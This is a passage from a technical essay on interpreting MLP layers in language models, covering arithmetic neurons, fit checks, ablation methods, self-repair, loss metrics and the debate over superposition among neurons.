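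Of the layer's 14,336 neurons, 28 had output vectors with more than 40 percent of their length inside the subspace, compared with about 6 percent for a random vector. Setting these 28 neurons to zero cut accuracy on addition from 95 to 24 percent. Setting the other 14,308 to zero instead cut it to 86 percent. Most of that 9-point drop came from problems with two large numbers, so the threshold probably excluded some neurons that track long periods.

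These neurons also form clusters by period (2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100), and each cluster writes to the plane for its own period. Each period needs two directions except 2, which needs one, so the 28 neurons write to about 11 readout directions. As in the small transformer, the outputs of the neurons in a cluster add up to a vector whose angle represents the sum.

Two neurons in the cluster with period 2 have almost identical output vectors within the subspace, with a cosine similarity of 0.997, but they aren't duplicates. One fires when an even and an odd number give an odd sum, and the other when two even numbers give an even sum. The second neuron's activation is always negative, so the two push the output in opposite directions. Zeroing both moves probability from the correct answer to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity.

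Llama uses the same neurons for questions such as "what month is six months after August?" It first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and later converts 14 to February. Feucht and colleagues found 16 neurons for months and 15 for weekdays, all among the 28. The readout directions of different tasks may therefore overlap.

For most tasks, nobody knows a formula to fit. *Logical subspace in LLMs* (2026) gives a method that doesn't need one. It keeps a vector's component within a subspace of k dimensions, replaces the rest with an average over neutral text, and searches for the subspace where this replacement changes the model's predictions least. Repeating the search for different values of k and scoring each subspace on held-out prompts shows how many dimensions are enough for the task. The method works on the residual stream, but an analyst could also apply it to an MLP layer's output.

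### Checking a fit

A regression with enough coefficients can fit any data. If it has q coefficients besides the constant and n data points of pure noise, it explains on average q/(n − 1) of the variance. In the modular-addition transformer, a polynomial of degree 2 has at most 12 such coefficients for 12,769 inputs, so chance would account for only about 0.1 percent of the variance. The helix is more prone to overfitting because it fits only 100 numbers with eight functions, not counting the sine with a period of 2, which is zero at every whole number. It would explain about 8 percent of the variance in pure noise, or more if the analyst also picked the best periods.

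To guard against overfitting, Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the helix to 80 percent of the numbers and tested it on the rest, where it still did better than principal components. When they shuffled the order of the numbers before fitting, the resulting helix had no causal effect.

A fit should also beat alternatives with the same freedom. In GPT-J, they ran the model on a problem with the wrong first number, replaced that number's vector with a fit to the correct one, and measured how much the correct answer's logit rose:

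| Replacement vector | Rise in logit | Share of full effect |
|---|---|---|
| Actual vector | 8.34 | 100% |
| Helix, nine functions | 7.21 | 86% |
| Top nine principal components | 6.13 | 73% |
| Polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 | 37% |

Principal components did better than the helix on some tasks (integer division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation), so the helix must leave out something that those tasks use.

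Another baseline is an equal number of random directions. On average, r random directions in a space of m dimensions capture r/m of the variance, or 2 percent for ten directions among 512 neurons. The analyst should also compare how the chosen and random directions affect predictions. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) does this for matrices that translate a model's intermediate vectors into predictions. Cutting such a matrix to its 64 strongest directions raised the error by 54 percent, while using 64 random directions raised it more than tenfold. A matrix trained with only 64 directions had an error within 7 percent of the full matrix's, so the 54 percent rise partly reflects how the directions were chosen.

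Finally, the analyst should remove the fitted part and test whether the remainder can still do the task. If it can, the fit has missed something the model can use. The fit to Nanda's transformer passes this test, since removing the ten directions raises the loss above chance level. The helix fit in GPT-J also passes, since removing the helix's dimensions from a number's vector harmed addition about as much as removing the whole vector.

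### What a high variance explained can miss

Variance explained measures the average size of the errors, but a task may depend on differences smaller than those errors. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a straight line to GPT-J's number representations, and it explained 99.7 percent of the variance. For sums below 100, adding numbers along this line gave the right answer less than 20 percent of the time, compared with more than 80 percent for GPT-J itself.

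The failure occurs because the errors in the points' positions on the line are too large. The numbers from 0 to 99 have a variance of 833, and 0.3 percent of that is 2.5, so a point is typically off by about 1.6, the square root of 2.5. Adding two numbers and comparing the result with a third point combines three such errors, which typically total 2.7. The total error must be below half a unit for the right answer to be identified. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, it is that small only about 15 percent of the time.

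A feature can also be essential and still contribute little variance. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to report two features of its input, one easy to compute and one hard, and reported both perfectly on held-out data. In the last hidden layer, the easy feature explained more than 50 percent of the variance and the hard one only about 5 percent. A fit could therefore explain 90 percent of this layer's variance and miss the hard feature. The gap narrowed when the network learned the hard feature first, so part of it came from the order of learning. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), which introduced the experiment, warns that the measure can count the same variance toward both features, so the shares don't have to add up to the total.

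Conversely, high-variance directions may be irrelevant to whatever reads the layer. *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* (2026) predicted brain recordings from language-model activations. Tens of dimensions were enough when chosen for their predictive value, with an average of 20 in one dataset. Matching that performance generally took hundreds of principal components. The study used brain recordings, not a later layer of the model, but the same problem can arise whenever an analyst picks directions by variance instead of by what the readout uses.

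A formula can fit the logits very well and still suggest the wrong mechanism. In the model that Yip and colleagues studied, cos(k(x + y − c)), summed over the key frequencies, explained 98 percent of the variance of the logits. Their integral implies an extra factor, |cos(k(x − y)/2)|, but including it lowered the figure to 86 percent, so the integral account looks wrong if judged by variance explained alone.

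They resolved this by splitting ReLU(z) into z/2 and |z|/2. For the part of the logits from |z|/2, the formula with the extra factor explained 99 percent of the variance, while the simpler one explained only 85 percent. The neurons do compute the integral, but most of them also contain a weaker wave at twice their main frequency. This wave boosts the correct answer when the extra factor is close to zero, which hides most of the factor's effect on the logits.

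## Ablating neurons and directions

Measuring how often neurons fire, how many dimensions an MLP layer uses or how well an approximation fits it can suggest that part of the layer is redundant, but only ablating that part shows whether the model still works without it. The result depends on what replaces the original activation, on whether the analyst removes the chosen units or everything else, on whether those units are single neurons, sets of neurons or directions, and on how later layers respond to the change.

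### Zero, the mean or a value from another input

Suppose a neuron's activation is 4 on half of all tokens and 6 on the other half. Setting it to zero changes it by 4 or 6, while setting it to its mean of 5 changes it by only 1. Resample ablation, which substitutes the activation from a randomly chosen token, changes it by 2 half the time and leaves it alone otherwise. For a neuron with mean μ and variance σ², the average squared changes are

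$$\text{zero: }\mu^2+\sigma^2\qquad\text{mean: }\sigma^2\qquad\text{resample: }2\sigma^2$$

or 26, 1 and 2 in this example. Zero ablation could make the neuron look vital, but nearly all of the change comes from its constant part, which the layer's bias could supply instead. Mean ablation is therefore a better test of whether one can delete a neuron for good. The choice matters less for a neuron that is silent on most tokens, because its mean is already close to zero.

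Mean ablation is riskier when it covers many neurons at once. Suppose seven neurons each have an activation of 7 on the name of a different day of the week and 0 on the other six. Over a list of the seven names, every neuron has a mean of 1, so mean ablation sets all seven to 1, a pattern that no real token produces. That pattern may affect later layers in ways unrelated to the missing information.

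Resampling avoids this problem if all the new activations come from the same token, but the results are noisy. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) averaged over 15 alternative prompts for each ablation and found that results differed widely between prompts. The input that supplies the new activations also determines what the ablation tests. If one sentence is about a secretary and the other is about several secretaries, swapping activations between them removes information about number but keeps the topic.

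### Removing units, keeping only them, and ablating directions

Removing a set of neurons tests whether they are necessary, while keeping only that set, as top-k pruning does, tests whether they are sufficient. A set can pass one test and fail the other, so both are worth running, as Feucht and colleagues did with Llama's 28 addition neurons.

To ablate a direction, write it as a vector v of length 1 and replace the activations a with

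$$a'=a-(a\cdot v)\,v+c\,v$$

where c is zero, the average of a·v, or its value on another input. If v has a single nonzero entry, this is the same as ablating one neuron. Otherwise it changes every neuron with a nonzero entry in v, which can mean thousands of neurons by a small amount each.

### Two duplicate neurons

Take two neurons that both have an activation of 1 whenever the text has some property, and that share the output vector u. Together they add 2u to the residual stream. A later layer reads the amount s of u and computes

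$$h=\mathrm{ReLU}(s)-\mathrm{ReLU}(s-1)$$

This equals s up to 1 and then stays at 1. Suppose there are only two possible next tokens and the correct one leads by 5h logits. The loss is then ln(1 + e^(−5h)).

| Neurons set to zero | s | h | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | 0.007 |
| Neuron 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.007 |
| Neuron 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.007 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |

If two neurons add the same vector to the residual stream, and a later layer gives the same output for one copy as for two, ablating either neuron leaves the loss unchanged. An analyst who tested the neurons one at a time would conclude that both were useless and delete them, which would reduce a model that relies on that output to guessing, even though either neuron alone is enough.

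To detect such pairs, write Δ for the rise in loss after an ablation and compute

$$I=\Delta_{12}-\Delta_1-\Delta_2$$

Here I is 0.686. It is positive when neurons can substitute for each other and negative when they cancel. For example, if one neuron adds u and another adds −u, removing either may do damage, while removing both changes nothing. A layer of 12,288 neurons has 75 million pairs, and running the model for each would be far too slow, so in practice one would use correlations to choose which pairs to test. For larger groups, one can remove the neurons in many random orders and average the effect of removing each neuron. In the earlier example of duplicate neurons, this gives each duplicate half of the total, or 0.343.

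### How later layers compensate

In the duplicate example, the second neuron does the same thing whether or not the first is present. In real models, later layers can also change their outputs to compensate for an ablation, which researchers call self-repair. They measure it by comparing a part's direct effect on the logits, where the outputs of all other parts are held fixed, to its total effect, where later layers can respond. If a part adds 4 to a logit and later layers make up 2.8 of that when it is removed, the direct effect of removing it is −4 and the total effect is −1.2.

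McGrath and colleagues measured both the direct and total effects in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They ablated each attention and MLP layer in turn and recorded the logit of the model's top answer. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large, since removing a layer also disrupts the layers that depend on it.

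Two reactions explained the difference. Ablating one attention layer often caused a later attention layer to add more to the answer's logit, which the researchers called the Hydra effect. Some late MLP layers that normally lower the top answer's logit also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two reactions together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, nearly all of the response came from the MLP layers.

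Only the first reaction resembles redundancy. Suppose an attention layer adds 4 to a logit, and a late MLP always subtracts half of what earlier layers have added. Ablating the attention layer then lowers the logit by 2 instead of 4, even though the MLP has no backup copy of the answer. So ablating a component can have a small total effect even when its information exists nowhere else in the model.

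Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair in several model families when they removed single attention heads on ordinary text. The repair was incomplete and varied a lot between prompts. Part of it came from the final normalisation, which divides the residual stream vector by its size. Suppose the vector has length 10, a head supplies 4 of the 20 points of a logit, and removing the head shortens the vector to 9. The remaining 16 points become 16 × 10/9, or about 17.8, so the logit falls by 2.2 instead of 4, even though the other components' outputs stay the same.

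More recent work suggests that layers counteract each other even without intervention. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the combined attention and MLP outputs that successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, neighbouring layers tended to write in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. For contributions of equal length, this means the second cancels about a fifth of the first. GPT-2 and Phi did not show this pattern.

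Two random vectors in Llama 3.1 8B's 4,096 dimensions would rarely have a cosine as low as −0.05, so −0.2 is well beyond chance. The pattern was absent early in the training of OLMo 7B and had begun to appear in the middle layers about a fifth of the way through, so the architecture alone doesn't produce it. MLP layers do most of the correcting. Their outputs tend to oppose those of the preceding attention layer and the previous MLP, while attention outputs tend to reinforce each other.

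To test for a causal link, Patrawala and colleagues rescaled one layer's contribution before the next layer received it. Doubling the contribution made the next layer's output oppose it more strongly, and the response was roughly linear. When they removed the contribution entirely, the next layer wrote partly in the same direction, compensating for some of the loss. This compensation was strongest in early layers. They caution that removing a whole contribution puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, and that the compensation may be a separate mechanism.

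The correction is also selective. If one layer adds a small amount δ along some direction, and the next layer responds by adding λδ, the total is

$$(1+\lambda)\,\delta$$

In pairs of layers where correction occurred, λ clustered around −1 and 0.5 for the fifty strongest directions in the first layer's contribution. At −1, the next layer cancels the direction completely, so ablating it would have little effect two layers later. At 0.5, ablating it would have one and a half times the expected effect. The calculation covers only a little over 15 percent of the contribution's variance and treats the next layer as linear. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that a layer adds several possible features and the next one removes the wrong ones, but they did not test this explanation.

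An analyst can separate these cases by recording later layers' outputs on the original run and holding them fixed during the ablation. If the loss rises much more when the later layers are fixed than when they are recomputed, the ablated part does something in normal use and the model can partly compensate for its absence. A neuron that has almost no effect in either test is a much better candidate for deletion. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the model may be more likely to compensate for more important parts, so ranking parts by their total effect could put some important ones near the bottom.

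### Facts spread over many neurons

Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so researchers can still understand how the model recalls it. They describe recall as following several interpretable paths.

Neurons can look unimportant when ablated one at a time without being duplicates. Suppose a correct answer leads by 3 logits and 40 neurons each add 0.15 to that lead. Removing any one of them leaves a lead of 2.85, and the model keeps giving the right answer until 20 are gone, even if each neuron responds to a different clue, such as the person's profession or country. For facts, it is therefore better to measure the change in the answer's logit than to check whether the answer changes, because the logit can show a loss of 0.15.

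Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output vector keeps roughly the same meaning when moved to most other layers. This may help explain how recall can use several paths, since neurons in different layers can promote the same concept by writing in similar directions. It also means that an analyst who searches only one layer for substitute neurons will miss some.

An unchanged test score after an ablation is weak evidence that a neuron does nothing, and the same problem affects attempts to remove knowledge deliberately. Unlearning methods train a model to stop answering questions on a hazardous subject, and developers usually judge them by how far the model's test score falls. In their second study, Shone and Dunlap examined published models that developers had trained to forget the cybersecurity part of WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. They compared the neurons in these models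 with those in the originals and concluded that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A low score after unlearning is therefore weak evidence that the facts are gone.

### Random and adversarial ablations

Suppose an analyst has marked 100 neurons as unimportant on some input. Removing all 100 together tests only one combination, while the stricter standard of parameter decomposition covers every combination. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, combinations even before counting partial removals, so no analyst can try them all.

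Random samples are a poor substitute because the most damaging combinations can be extremely rare. Take ten copies of the duplicate neuron from the earlier example and multiply each one's activation by a random number between 0 and 1. The loss rises only if the ten numbers add up to less than 1, which has a probability of

$$\frac{1}{10!}\approx\frac{1}{3{,}600{,}000}$$

A thousand random ablations would almost certainly reveal no failure, and the analyst might conclude that all ten neurons were unimportant. An adversary that reduced all ten at once would find the failure immediately.

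An adversarial search normally uses gradients. It starts from a set of partial ablations, calculates how a small change to each would affect the error, shifts each one in the direction that increases the error, within the permitted range, and repeats. In the four-layer model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, random partial ablation of unimportant subcomponents raised the loss by only 0.13 nats, from 2.71 to 2.84. After 40 steps of adversarial search, the predictions diverged from the original model's by 1.35 nats. Loss and divergence are different measures, but the gap between 0.13 and 1.35 is large enough to show that the random tests missed much of the damage partial ablation can do.

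Passing an adversarial test isn't proof either, because the search may fail. In the example with ten duplicates, the later layer's response is flat while the total is above 1, so the gradient is zero and gives the search no direction to follow. Starting the search from several points, including one with every unimportant neuron removed, would help.

An adversary creates combinations of activations that no real text produces, but some robustness is still useful in practice because it lets an analyst combine explanations of different prompts. If an analyst explains one prompt with neurons A and B and another with neurons C and D, a joint explanation has to include all four. The explanation of the first prompt must then still work with C and D switched on, although they are unimportant for that prompt.

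### When ablating a direction misleads

Replacing the activation along a direction with its value from another input can change the model's answer even if the layer has no part in the task. Suppose a layer's hidden activations vary along a unit vector d that tracks some feature, but W_out maps d to zero. A second unit vector r, orthogonal to d, has a strong effect on the output, but the activations have no component along r on these inputs. The activations are d when the feature is present and −d when it is absent, so the layer writes nothing in either case.

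Now take the direction halfway between them, v = (d + r)/√2. Its value is 1/√2 on the first input and −1/√2 on the second. Replacing the first value with the second gives

$$a'=d-\sqrt{2}\,v=d-(d+r)=-r$$

The replacement has activated r, so the layer now has a large effect on the output. An analyst searching for the direction with the strongest effect would find something like v and might conclude that the layer stores the feature there.

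Makelov, Lange and Nanda described this illusion in 2023 in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* and reported examples in GPT-2 Small and, for factual recall, in the larger GPT-2 XL. They call d a disconnected direction and r a dormant one. MLP layers have many disconnected directions. In GPT-2, the output matrix maps to zero a subspace with at least three-quarters of the hidden activation space's dimensions.

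Two checks reveal the illusion in this example. The first repeats the replacement using only r, the part of v that W_out doesn't ignore. The activation along r is zero on both inputs, so the output doesn't change. The second replaces all the layer's activations with those from the other input. This also has no effect, because W_out maps −d to zero. An analyst should be suspicious when replacing one direction has a large effect but replacing the whole layer has none.

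However, a large disconnected part isn't enough to dismiss a direction. Suppose two neurons have the same output vector and their activations are always f and −f, so they cancel. Here d is (1, −1)/√2, r is (1, 1)/√2, and v is (1, 0), which is neuron 1. Replacing neuron 1's activation therefore counts as an illusion by the definition above, even though neuron 1 does write f and neuron 2 does cancel it. The same concern applies to neurons in general, because in GPT-2, averaged over a layer's neurons, at least three-quarters of the squared length of a neuron's direction lies in the space that W_out maps to zero.

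Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues broadened this objection in a 2024 reply, arguing that intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet Makelov's definition, and that the examples found in practice came from how the directions were trained and evaluated. The objection seems right about the definition, but the original warning still matters for anyone who finds directions by optimisation. Replacing an activation shows what the model would do with the altered value, but the analyst still has to check that the part responsible for the effect varies on real inputs. The two cancelling neurons are redundant as a pair, because deleting both leaves the output unchanged.

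### Fraction of loss recovered

Researchers often summarise an ablation or an approximation by the fraction of loss recovered, the score also used to find how many output directions Llama's middle layer needs. It is the share of the loss increase from a baseline ablation that the change avoids. The baseline is usually zero ablation of the whole layer or stream, which can raise the loss so much that a poor result scores well. Suppose a model has a loss of 2 nats, and zeroing its residual stream in the middle raises this to 13, which is worse than the 10.8 from guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens. An approximation with a loss of 3 then scores (13 − 3)/(13 − 2), or 91 percent, although perplexity has risen from 7.4 to 20.1.

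An approximation scores lower when the baseline ablation raises the loss less. The LessWrong post *how to better report sparse autoencoder performance* uses mean ablation as the baseline. If mean ablation gave a loss of 7 in this example, the same approximation would score 80 percent. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026) uses no ablation baseline. It reports 2 minus the ratio of the new loss to the original loss, which is 50 percent here. It warns against comparing this number with scores that use zero ablation, such as those of Bricken and colleagues.

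Scores for different parts of a model aren't comparable either. If zeroing a single MLP layer raises the loss only from 2.00 to 2.10, recovering 91 percent leaves a rise of 0.009 nats, less than a hundredth of the rise in the previous example. An analyst should therefore report the three losses along with the percentage.

### Converting loss into training compute

Late in training, a small improvement in loss takes a lot of compute, and neither the percentage nor the raw loss reflects this. An alternative is to report what share of its total training compute the original model had used when it reached the altered model's loss. Bushnaq and colleagues did this for their decomposition. The third column below shows the fraction of loss recovered if uniform guessing were the baseline.

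| Subcomponents in use | Loss | Fraction of loss recovered | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2.72 | 99.9% | 82% |
| Unimportant ones partly ablated at random | 2.84 | 98.4% | 27% |
| Importance above 0 | 2.94 | 97.2% | 12% |
| Importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 96.2% | 8% |

The fraction of loss recovered is nearly the same in all four rows, but the equivalent compute falls tenfold across them. Even a 0.01 nat increase in loss was equivalent to losing almost a fifth of the training compute.

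If checkpoints from training aren't available, one can estimate the conversion from a curve fitted to models of different sizes. Suppose the loss falls with compute C as E + A/C^α, where E is the lowest loss any model could reach. If L_full is the original model's loss and L_new the altered model's, the equivalent share of compute is

$$\left(\frac{L_{\text{full}}-E}{L_{\text{new}}-E}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

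With E = 1.5, α = 0.15 and an original loss of 2, the approximation that recovered 91 percent of the loss would be equivalent to training with 0.07 percent of the compute. The 2.9 percent rise in loss that Tigges and colleagues measured after pruning would be equivalent to training with 48 percent. These constants are illustrative, and the results are sensitive to them. With E = 1, for example, the 48 percent would become 69 percent. Still, a rise in loss that looks modest could be equivalent to losing about a third or more of the training compute.

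Using checkpoints introduces its own bias, probably making the equivalent share of compute look too high. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, which reduces the loss, so a checkpoint from the middle is worse than a model trained to completion with the same compute. A completed model would therefore need less compute to match the altered one. Bushnaq and colleagues add that comparing the figure between models assumes their developers used compute about equally efficiently. With that caveat, they cite a figure of 10 percent for GPT-4 with a single layer's activations replaced by the output of a 16-million-unit sparse autoencoder, a network that reconstructs activations from a small number of active units.

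## Telling redundant coding from compressed coding

Ablating a neuron may do no damage because other neurons duplicate it, because it performs only a small part of a computation that many neurons share, or because later layers compensate. An analyst therefore has to combine several measurements to tell whether a layer has spare neurons, spreads one feature over many neurons, or packs many features into a few.

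### What each measurement shows

| Measurement | Spare neurons | One feature spread over many neurons | Many features packed into few neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons active on a token | Copies fire together, or some never fire | Many fire for one feature | Several fire for each feature, in different combinations |
| Descriptions of single neurons | Several neurons share one description | Related but partial descriptions | Several unrelated uses for each neuron |
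| Dimensions of the hidden activations | Fewer than the neurons | Often only a few per feature | About as many as the neurons |
| Predicting a neuron from the others | Accurate | Accurate only if the neurons respond to the feature in similar ways | Inaccurate |
| Removing one neuron | No damage after merging | Slight damage to one feature | Damage to several unrelated features |
| Removing a group | Damage only once every copy is gone | Damage to one feature, growing with the group | Damage to many features |
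| Number of features | Fewer than the neurons | Fewer than the neurons | More than the neurons |

A layer in which each neuron represents a single, distinct feature would also match the last column on two rows. Its activations would occupy about as many dimensions as it has neurons, and the neurons would predict one another poorly. Dimension counts and fits can rule out duplicate neurons, but they can't distinguish this layer from one with superposition. That requires counting features, which is the hardest of these measurements to obtain.

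Most real layers probably contain some of each, so the table works better for a group of neurons or a single task than for a whole layer. Several common results also have two explanations:

| Pattern | Possible explanations | Test that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Removing any one neuron changes nothing | The neuron is idle, or it has duplicates | Remove it together with the neurons most correlated with it |
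| Many neurons fire on one prompt | One feature uses them all, or many features use a few each | Change one property of the prompt at a time and see which neurons change |
| The activations occupy few dimensions | The neurons are redundant, or the text is too narrow | Repeat the measurement on varied text |
| Many neurons write to the same few directions | They are duplicates, or each supplies a different part of a function | Merge them and measure accuracy on the task |
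| A neuron responds to unrelated inputs | It serves several packed features, or it adds the same thing for all of them | Read what the neuron adds on each input |
| A learned dictionary has more features than the layer has neurons | The layer uses superposition, or the dictionary splits or invents features | Train the dictionary again from a new starting point, and compare its features with the layer's own computation |

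Much of the dispute about superposition in MLP neurons comes down to the last row.

### The case for superposition among neurons

The toy models of Elhage and colleagues show why a network might pack more features into a space than it has dimensions. For example, five features can share a plane if their directions are 72 degrees apart. When only feature 1 is active, with strength 1, the readouts are 1 for feature 1, 0.31 for its two neighbours, and −0.81 for the other two. Subtracting 0.31 from each readout and then applying a ReLU sets the readouts of the four inactive features to zero.

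But if features 1 and 3 are active together, each reads only 0.19, while feature 2, which lies between them, reads 0.62. The same ReLU then passes feature 2 and zeroes out both features that are present. Packing therefore works only if the features rarely occur together. Many features of language rarely co-occur, including most names and phrases.

Bricken and colleagues suggested that a small network uses this trick to approximate a much larger, sparser one. To look for the larger network's features, they trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of their 512-neuron layer:

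$$a\approx b+\sum_i f_i(a)\,d_i$$

Here each d_i is a feature's direction in the space of neurons, f_i is how active the feature is, and b is a constant. When there are more directions than neurons, the same activations can be decomposed in many ways, so the training includes a penalty that favours having only a few features active at a time. The dictionaries had between 512 and 131,072 features. The most closely studied one had 4,096, including some that responded to one kind of text, had matching effects on the output and did not correspond to any single neuron.

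A sparse autoencoder is a fairly weak method, about as powerful as an MLP layer. It was chosen deliberately, because a stronger method might recover features from the activations that the model itself can't read. This makes the features more credible, but it doesn't give a count of them, because the researcher chooses the dictionary's size. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) estimate an effective number of features from the entropy of the autoencoder's activations, much as effective rank does for dimensions. The estimate still depends on the dictionary. If one dictionary has a feature for "Tuesday" and another splits it into Tuesdays in news and Tuesdays in emails, the second gives a higher count for the same layer.

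Polysemantic neurons are weaker evidence of compressed coding than they seem. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, but some neurons were still polysemantic. Cammarata reports that architectural improvements to InceptionV1, an early image model, raised the share of easily interpreted neurons in its last layer from almost none to 99 to 100 percent, with the same model size and training data. If a shortage of neurons had caused the polysemanticity, better architecture alone should not have removed it.

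The toy models also mostly concern storing features, while an MLP layer has to compute them. One toy model seemed to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons, and its loss was lower than if it had represented just 50 of them. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traces the lower loss to a flaw in the setup. The model's noisy residual stream mixed the inputs, which in effect mixed the training targets. The improvement grew with the amount of mixing and vanished without it. This removes one apparent demonstration of computation in superposition, though small layers that compute more features than they have neurons are easy to build by hand.

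### Linsefors's case against

Linsefors limits the claim to well-trained networks at or near full capacity, since a network with spare capacity doesn't have to compress anything. In such networks, Linsefors expects compression in the residual stream but not among the MLP neurons, and gives four reasons.

One reason is that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, since the errors could build up over many layers. A rough estimate suggests that the interference from a single layer of packed neurons would be tolerable. Suppose 50 features are active with strength 1 along random directions in GPT-2's residual stream of 768 dimensions. The interference on any one readout then has a typical size of √(50/768), or 0.26. It would be 0.13 for random directions among a layer's 3,072 neurons. If the two sources of interference are independent, they combine to 0.29, only slightly worse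 than the stream alone.

Turner and colleagues measured interference in a trained one-layer transformer with a 256-dimensional residual stream. They calculated "virtual weights", which measure how strongly two components are connected through the stream. The largest virtual weight from the token "IN" to the output promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so the connection can only make predictions worse. But its effect is tiny, because other paths usually push the probability of "utions" close to zero.

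Removing the 70 percent of virtual weights with the least effect raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85 percent raised it by 0.1. The weights with the largest effects were overwhelmingly helpful, and their effects were ten times as large as those of any harmful weight. Interference from the narrow stream is therefore real, but this model tolerates it well. The experiment doesn't show how much more interference the model could tolerate from its neurons.

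Linsefors also argues that the residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do, and arithmetic supports this. GPT-2's 12 MLP layers have 36,864 neurons, all writing to the same 768 dimensions, or 48 neurons per dimension. Llama 3.1 8B has 112 per dimension. The attention layers write to the stream as well. But the neurons may need compression too. If a model could benefit from detecting a million rare phrases, 36,864 neurons would be too few to give each phrase its own.

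Third, correcting the errors is probably not worthwhile. In the example with five features in a plane, cleaning up all five readouts takes five ReLU neurons. If a layer packed its features to save neurons, the next layer would use up the neurons saved. This argument seems good when a later layer needs each feature separately. It is weaker when the later layer was going to apply a ReLU to some combination of the features anyway, because the correction may then need no extra neurons.

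Finally, Linsefors points out that parameter decomposition found fewer live MLP subcomponents than neurons. If the layers computed more features than they have neurons and wrote each one in its own direction, one would expect more subcomponents than neurons. Of the four reasons, only this one rests on a direct count, but the count comes from one small model, and the decomposition left out a substantial part of what that model had learned. Rare features are the easiest to miss because they affect the average loss least, and a network would also be most likely to pack them.

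Together, these arguments make heavy superposition among neurons less likely than many researchers assumed, without ruling out some packing of rare features.

### Storing more facts than neurons

A layer's capacity for facts depends on its number of weights, so language models storing more facts than they have neurons doesn't prove that the neurons use superposition. *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula that sets the weights of an MLP to store a given set of facts, without training. The MLP needs a number of weights proportional to F log F to store F facts, which is the best possible rate, and it works inside a transformer block.

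The logarithm appears because choosing one of F possible answers takes log₂ F bits. An MLP layer in GPT-2 has about 4.7 million weights. If each weight could store one bit, an illustrative figure, the layer could hold 262,144 facts of 18 bits each, or 85 per neuron.

Whether this is superposition depends on whether each fact counts as a feature. An essay on the Transformer Circuits Thread, a site for interpretability research, distinguishes composition from superposition, both of which are often called distributed representation. Three neurons for colours and three for shapes can represent nine coloured shapes by composition, even though each neuron has only one meaning. A layer can also identify a person by adding up clues about nationality, profession and century.

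Shone and Dunlap found that the neurons involved in recalling a fact generally represent related concepts, which is consistent with composition. But composition helps little with arbitrary facts, such as telephone numbers, where the clues for one answer are no help in predicting another. A layer that stored many such facts efficiently would need neurons that each contribute to many unrelated answers.

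### Transcoder features that copy neurons

If neurons are arbitrary mixtures, a transcoder with many more features than the layer has neurons should learn directions unlike any neuron's. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) tested this on 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models.

They needed a way to compare a transcoder feature, which reads one direction, with a gated neuron, which has two sets of input weights. When the gate value g is large and positive, SiLU(g) is close to g, so the activation is roughly g·u. Its gradient with respect to the layer's input is then

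$$\nabla a\approx u\,w_{\text{gate}}+g\,w_{\text{up}}$$

If g and u have similar sizes, the gradient points along w_up + w_gate when u is positive and along w_up − w_gate when u is negative, so each pole has its own reading direction.

Shabalin and Piotrowski call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its reading and writing directions both have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron. Such matches can't be due to chance, because in Gemma 3 4B, which has 2,560 dimensions and 20,480 poles per layer, the best match for a random direction would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.08.

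Two-thirds of the way through each model, they found:

| Model | Neuron features as a share of the dictionary | Share of all feature activations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 4.5% | 47.1% |
| Qwen3 14B | 11.8% | 57.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.2% | 59.2% |

Neuron features are a small part of most dictionaries, but on average they fire more than ten times as often as other features. In Gemma 3 4B, they account for almost no activations in early layers and over half from the middle layers onward.

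Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons for addition in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, and Shabalin and Piotrowski found transcoder features in the same layer that match these neurons. Ablating those features' contributions cut accuracy on addition from 94.3 to 30.6 percent.

To find out whether the remaining features are real, they trained pairs of transcoders on Gemma 3 4B that differed only in their random starting weights. Even with a million features, only about 22,000 appeared in both runs, which is close to the number of poles. They conclude that most of the features a transcoder learns reliably are neuron features.

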